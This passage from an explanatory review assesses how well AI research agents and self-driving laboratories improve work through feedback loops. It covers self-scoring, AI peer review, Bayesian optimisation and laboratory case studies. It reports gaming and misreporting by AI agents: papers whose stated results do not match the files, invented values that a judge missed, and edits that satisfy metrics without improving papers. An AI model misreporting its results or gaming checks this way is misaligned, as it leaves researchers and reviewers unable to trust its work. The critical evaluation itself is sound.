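These gains are weak evidence of better research because each agent scored its own work. Agents also revised only after a low score, and if scores are noisy, an unusually low one will tend to rise the next time even if the revision changes nothing. Re-scoring some unrevised work would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect.

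The agents also varied greatly in how strictly they judged. When all three graded all 117 finished papers, Codex gave an average of 2.9 out of 10, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. A lenient agent using the same threshold will stop revising sooner. In 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, the most lenient agent, the reported results or methods didn't match the files, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex.

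Reviewers that read only the paper can miss such problems. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, about the same as typical human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When the three agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points. The Stanford tool also favoured acceptance for 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. The judge in AutoResearchClaw's ablation had similarly failed to detect invented values.

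### When an AI reviewer guides the revision

*AppliedScientist* comes closest to a controlled test of AI feedback. It revised 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, over five rounds. According to the system's own AI reviewer, the papers improved more when reviews guided the revisions than when the same fixed self-review prompt guided them each round.

The papers' average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, but the second figure counts only the best revision of each paper, which favours lucky scores. If repeated reviews of the same paper varied with a standard deviation of half a point, taking the highest of five scores would add about 0.6 points by chance. The average also rose from round to round, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

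The same reviewer guided the revisions and scored the results. As a check, the developers also used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had played no part in the revisions. Its scores rose less, from 5.50 to 6.15, again using the best revision. This evidence is useful but limited, because that reviewer is poor at separating accepted from rejected papers. The developers didn't use it to score the papers revised with the fixed prompt, and no human experts graded the revised papers.

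By the developers' count, the system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines and unclear writing, but only two of 18 weaknesses in the idea. The gap is partly due to the agent's instructions, which were to leave a criticism unresolved if answering it would mean changing the paper's central contribution. The result shows that the system could strengthen an existing study, but not whether the same feedback could have led to a better idea if the agent had been free to change direction.

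*HLER* (2026) found a similar pattern in 12 economics projects. The average score from an AI reviewer rose from 4.8 to 6.3 over several drafts. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3. Scores can also rise without new evidence. The system in *APRES* (2026) rewrites papers without running experiments, and its revisions raised the papers' predicted impact.

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured six kinds of broken reasoning in 390 AI-written papers, such as repeated material and tables that no other section mentions. AI systems then revised every paper for up to three rounds. General instructions to improve the paper left most of these problems in place.

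Telling the model exactly which problems to fix improved the measures, often without improving the paper. In one case, the model deleted a repeated sentence along with its four citations. In another, it filled a conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which supported no particular claim.

Oh and colleagues got better results when a second model compared each edit with the original paper, the code and the experiment records, and undid unsupported changes. In the second case, this version added one reference, to the table that supported the claim. The system broke rules, such as preserving citations and reported numbers, in 23% of rounds without the second model and in none with the full system. But the same measures guided the revisions and judged the results, so a blind comparison by human readers would better test whether the reasoning improved.

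### The paper that passed peer review

The best-known success is a paper by the second version of The AI Scientist, the system with the four-stage tree search. Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-written but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it as planned. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

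The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted, although getting only one accepted could easily be bad luck. In their own review, the researchers judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

People also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, although they didn't edit the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers at a higher total cost. But someone would still have had to recognise the good ones, and the agents in the other studies lacked that kind of judgement. According to an editorial on The Point, peer review at *Nature* led the researchers to tone down their claim to have automated the whole research process, because people had helped filter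 the outputs.

The task also had looser requirements than a shadow evaluation. The AI Scientist could choose any question within the workshop's broad theme, and the workshop welcomed negative results, which the successful paper reported. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to answer a particular question, and a weak negative result didn't count as an answer.

Another system, Zochi, later had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. The main proceedings have a higher standard for acceptance than a workshop, but people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to reviewers.

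A paper passes peer review when informed readers find it convincing enough for that venue. Reviewers usually have a few hours and don't check every detail, so an accepted paper's code may not match its text. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed about whether to accept roughly one in four. Repeating the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

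An acceptance is also weak evidence of a system's reliability unless its developers report every submission. Lu and colleagues did, but others could submit dozens of papers and mention only those accepted.

### Would a single pass do worse?

Shadow evaluation, *Into the Unknown* and ResearchArena all tested agents that could review and revise their work. The agents' failures show that these loops weren't good enough, but a single pass might have done even worse.

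A few results suggest that loops would help even without such a score. In Lee and colleagues' early experiments, agents often stopped without a complete submission, so the researchers began relaunching them. If the personality agent had stopped at its first draft, it would have kept a main claim that later experiments overturned. Lu and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's papers got better scores when its tree search ran more experiments. However, those scores came from their own AI reviewer, which accepted about half of the 2025 ICLR papers that the conference had rejected.

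A direct test would give the same question and budget to a loop and to several independent single-pass attempts. Experts who didn't know which was which would then grade the loop's first and final drafts and the best single-pass paper. But an agent choosing the best single-pass paper without a score would need the same judgement that the loops lacked.

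## Does the same hold when experiments happen in a physical laboratory?

The same is partly true in a physical laboratory. Adaptive methods usually need fewer experiments than random or fixed plans, and in the median published comparison they need one-sixth as many. But most of this evidence comes from statistical methods that adjust a few settings. The evidence that language-model agents revise their hypotheses well after real experiments consists mainly of a few individual cases without controls.

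### What changes at the bench

Autoresearch can run 100 five-minute trials overnight. If each trial required growing yeast for 20 hours, 100 trials run one after another would take 12 weeks. Laboratories therefore tend to run a few rounds of many tests each, so an agent has to choose all the tests in a round before seeing any of that round's results. The agent then adapts to results less efficiently, as in the earlier search for a bad edit.

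Laboratory results are also noisy, and repeating a measurement costs money. In a yeast study described below, every condition had at least ten replicates, and about a third of the 976 chemical measurements were for quality control. A coding agent can undo a mistake by restoring an old file, but a failed laboratory experiment may have used up a sample and a month of work.

Physical experiments often lack cheap trials and a trustworthy score, two of the conditions that favour loops. But when each experiment is expensive, it makes sense to put much more effort into choosing it.

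### How many experiments can adapting save?

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that run experiments with software that chooses them. The software usually relies on Bayesian optimisation, the method that Pelleriti and colleagues used to tune evolved programs. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much this helps. One of their two main measures is the acceleration factor:

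AF = n_ref / n_adaptive.

Here n_ref is the number of experiments that a reference plan, such as random sampling, needs to reach a given target, and n_adaptive is the number the adaptive method needs. For example, random sampling needs 69 experiments for a 50% chance of finding at least one result in the top 1%. An adaptive method with an acceleration factor of six would need about 12.

The reported factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The table shows some of them.

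| Goal | Adjustable settings | Compared with | Type of test | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best synthesis temperature | 1 | Human researchers | Simulation | 1.3 |
| Film that withstands heat and light | 3 | Fixed grid | Physical experiments | 2.5 |
| Longer battery life | 4 | Random sampling | Past data | 2 to 5 |
| Gold nanoparticles | 7 | Random sampling | Physical experiments | 10 |
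| Tough structures | 4 | Fixed grid | Physical experiments | 18 |
| Brighter quantum dots | 9 | Evenly spread plan | Physical experiments | 37.5 |
| Palladium films | 4 | Random sampling | Model built from past data | 100 |

Only seven of the 33 factors that Adesiji and colleagues list come from physical experiments. Most of the others come from replaying past data, where the software looks up an experiment's result instead of running it. This costs little, but it limits the search to experiments that someone has already done.

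Some of the larger factors are also easy to misread. The quantum-dot system trained on 150 evenly spread experiments, then beat the best of them after four of its own. Dividing 150 by 4 gives a factor of 37.5, but the whole campaign took 154 experiments, so it doesn't show that an adaptive search from scratch would have been 37.5 times as fast.

The factor also depends on the choice of target. In the study of tough structures, it was 18 with one target and 56 with another. A method can also find a good result much sooner without finding a much better one. In the same study, the adaptive method's best result was only about 1.2 times the reference plan's after the same number of experiments, a ratio called the enhancement factor.

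The gain shrinks under several conditions:

- **Few settings to adjust.** With only one temperature to choose, human researchers needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed ten. Acceleration factors tended to be higher in searches with more settings.
- **Long campaigns.** The enhancement factor typically peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or 40 to 80 for a search with four settings. After that, random sampling gradually caught up.
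- **Little room for improvement.** If the best possible material is only 20% better than the median one, no method can beat random sampling by much more than 20%.
- **Broad peaks.** If many combinations of settings work well, random sampling soon finds one.
- **Noise.** In simulations, noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed to reach the peak advantage, especially where small changes in the settings had large effects.

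Random sampling is also a weak baseline, because chemists don't choose experiments at random. In one replay of past data on a chemical reaction, 50 expert chemists got 15% higher yields than the software over the first five experiments. The software was ahead by the fifteenth, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. The chemists' knowledge helped most at the start, before the software had results to learn from.

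### Do language models use laboratory results?

A language model starts with some of a chemist's or biologist's knowledge, so it can choose promising first experiments. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) tested whether it also learns from the results. Agents had five rounds to find genes that affect a trait in human cells, choosing 128 genes per round from past experiments. In the control, the agents received shuffled results that no longer matched the genes.

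Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 relevant genes per dataset with real results and 54 with shuffled ones. Agents built on smaller open models were no better at using feedback, and classical methods beat them on most of the datasets. These models are old, but the control is a good one because an agent that does just as well with shuffled results is relying on prior knowledge.

This makes comparisons with random selection hard to interpret. *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), from the biotechnology company Owkin, reports that agents given results in rounds found 166–185% more relevant genes than random selection. Prior knowledge could explain much of that difference.

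Newer evidence is mixed. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model could adjust a prediction model and the rule for choosing what to measure next. Across 36 assays, or laboratory tests, repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation at the start. Replacing a detailed report on the results with a single score also made almost no difference. The study didn't show that the methods were equivalent, so a small benefit is still possible.

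In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) instead split the work between a language model and a separately trained model. They collected 1,389 past CRISPR screens, experiments that alter many genes to see which ones affect a trait, and trained the second model on most of them to learn how results should guide the next choice. On a new screen, the language model picks 100 genes per round for the first three rounds, and the trained model picks 100 per round for the other seven.

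On 20 later screens, this system found 27.7% of the relevant genes after testing about 5% of the candidates. That was 5.67 times as many as random selection would find, and more than either the trained model or a language model found alone. In one example, the trained model's fourth batch contained 11 relevant genes with access to the earlier results and seven without it. The language model's training data may have included reports of some of these published screens, so its first choices might be worse on a new problem.

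### A robot scientist that revised one hypothesis

Choosing genes from a list is narrower than forming and revising a hypothesis. A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attempts the whole cycle using Eve, a successor to the robot scientist Adam. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it works:

1. A logic program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns. A statistical model then links these patterns to the levels of amino acids in yeast cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.
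2. For each amino acid that the system investigates, it selects the hypothesis with the strongest statistical link.
3. Agents based on GPT-4o write several versions of an experimental plan, choose one and convert it into instructions for the robots. A person checks that the plan is safe.
4. The robots grow yeast for 20 hours with and without the nutrient and a source of stress, such as a toxic chemical. They also test a second nutrient that should have no special effect.
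5. Software measures growth, analyses the chemicals inside the cells and stores the results in a database.
6. The system can use the measurements to form a new hypothesis and start again.

For instance, yeast strains that tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain little arginine, so the system predicted that adding arginine would help yeast survive lithium. It didn't. The table shows all nine predictions about how well the yeast would resist stress:

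| Added nutrient | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
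| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change |

Only the aminoadipate hypothesis came from revising an earlier one. After glutamate unexpectedly improved resistance to formic acid, the system modelled how growth depended on the chemicals inside the acid-treated cells. It then chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock. Adding aminoadipate partly rescued the yeast, improving growth by about 7% for each millimole per litre.

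The result is encouraging, and Brunnsåker and colleagues report it as a new finding. However, aminoadipate levels inside the cells fell when they should have risen, so the proposed explanation may be wrong. Both the acid and the supplement were also highly toxic on their own, which makes their combined effect harder to interpret.

The last hypothesis in the table concerned proline and formic acid, a combination that the system had already tested as a control for aminoadipate. The system could therefore check the prediction against existing data in the database instead of running a new experiment. The data didn't support the prediction.

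Chalmers calls this a closed-loop laboratory in Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The description is fair, but the study includes only one hypothesis that was revised after an experiment. Two of the first seven predictions about resistance were right, and so was the revised one. One success isn't enough to show that revising hypotheses raises the success rate. A useful control would test several revised hypotheses alongside the next ones on the original list.

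People still prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, and transferred files between computers that weren't connected. They also set the system's scope and limits.

### Robin's two rounds of drugs

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, gives language models a larger role. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reviewing the literature, Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, proposed a laboratory test for this, and ranked 30 candidate drugs.

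The researchers tested the top five drugs. (*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's own account, gives the number as ten.) Robin's data-analysis agent found that one of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells take up more material. Robin then proposed measuring how the drug changed gene activity, and the measurements showed a threefold increase in the activity of a gene that helps cells remove fats.

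Robin also used the first results to suggest more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Robin's original strategy and the type of test stayed the same between rounds, but the first results narrowed its search for drugs.

The analysis agent reported that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both found a benefit, but an error of that size could easily mislead the next round. Robin can run ten independent analyses and combine them, though this won't correct a mistake they all share.

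People chose which candidates to test, ran every experiment and told the analysis agent what kind of analysis to do. They also replaced the material that Robin had proposed for the cells to consume with fluorescent beads, because those were available. According to Rodriques and colleagues, a later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, includes tests in cells derived from human donors.

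Ghareeb and colleagues present ripasudil as evidence that Robin can improve its hypotheses through feedback. But they didn't test the next ten drugs on the original list. Without that control, it isn't clear whether the first round's results improved the second batch or whether testing more drugs was enough to find a better one.

### Slow feedback and broken equipment

These cases fit the argument in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal". In mathematics, a program can check huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so agents have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

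Physical validation of a closed loop is also rare outside biomedicine. Ding and colleagues found only one externally validated loop in their survey, that of CAMEO, a 2020 system that searched for better materials.

Automation speeds up experiments but also creates new ways for them to fail. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and bake powders to make new materials. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient can stop the work. The robots can't always recover by themselves, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

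The A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson. This speed is different from an acceleration factor of 100, because a laboratory can run more experiments per day without choosing them any better.

Misreading a result can do more damage than a jammed rack because the experiments continue. If an agent records a failed synthesis as a success, it may plan the next round of experiments around a material it never made. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.
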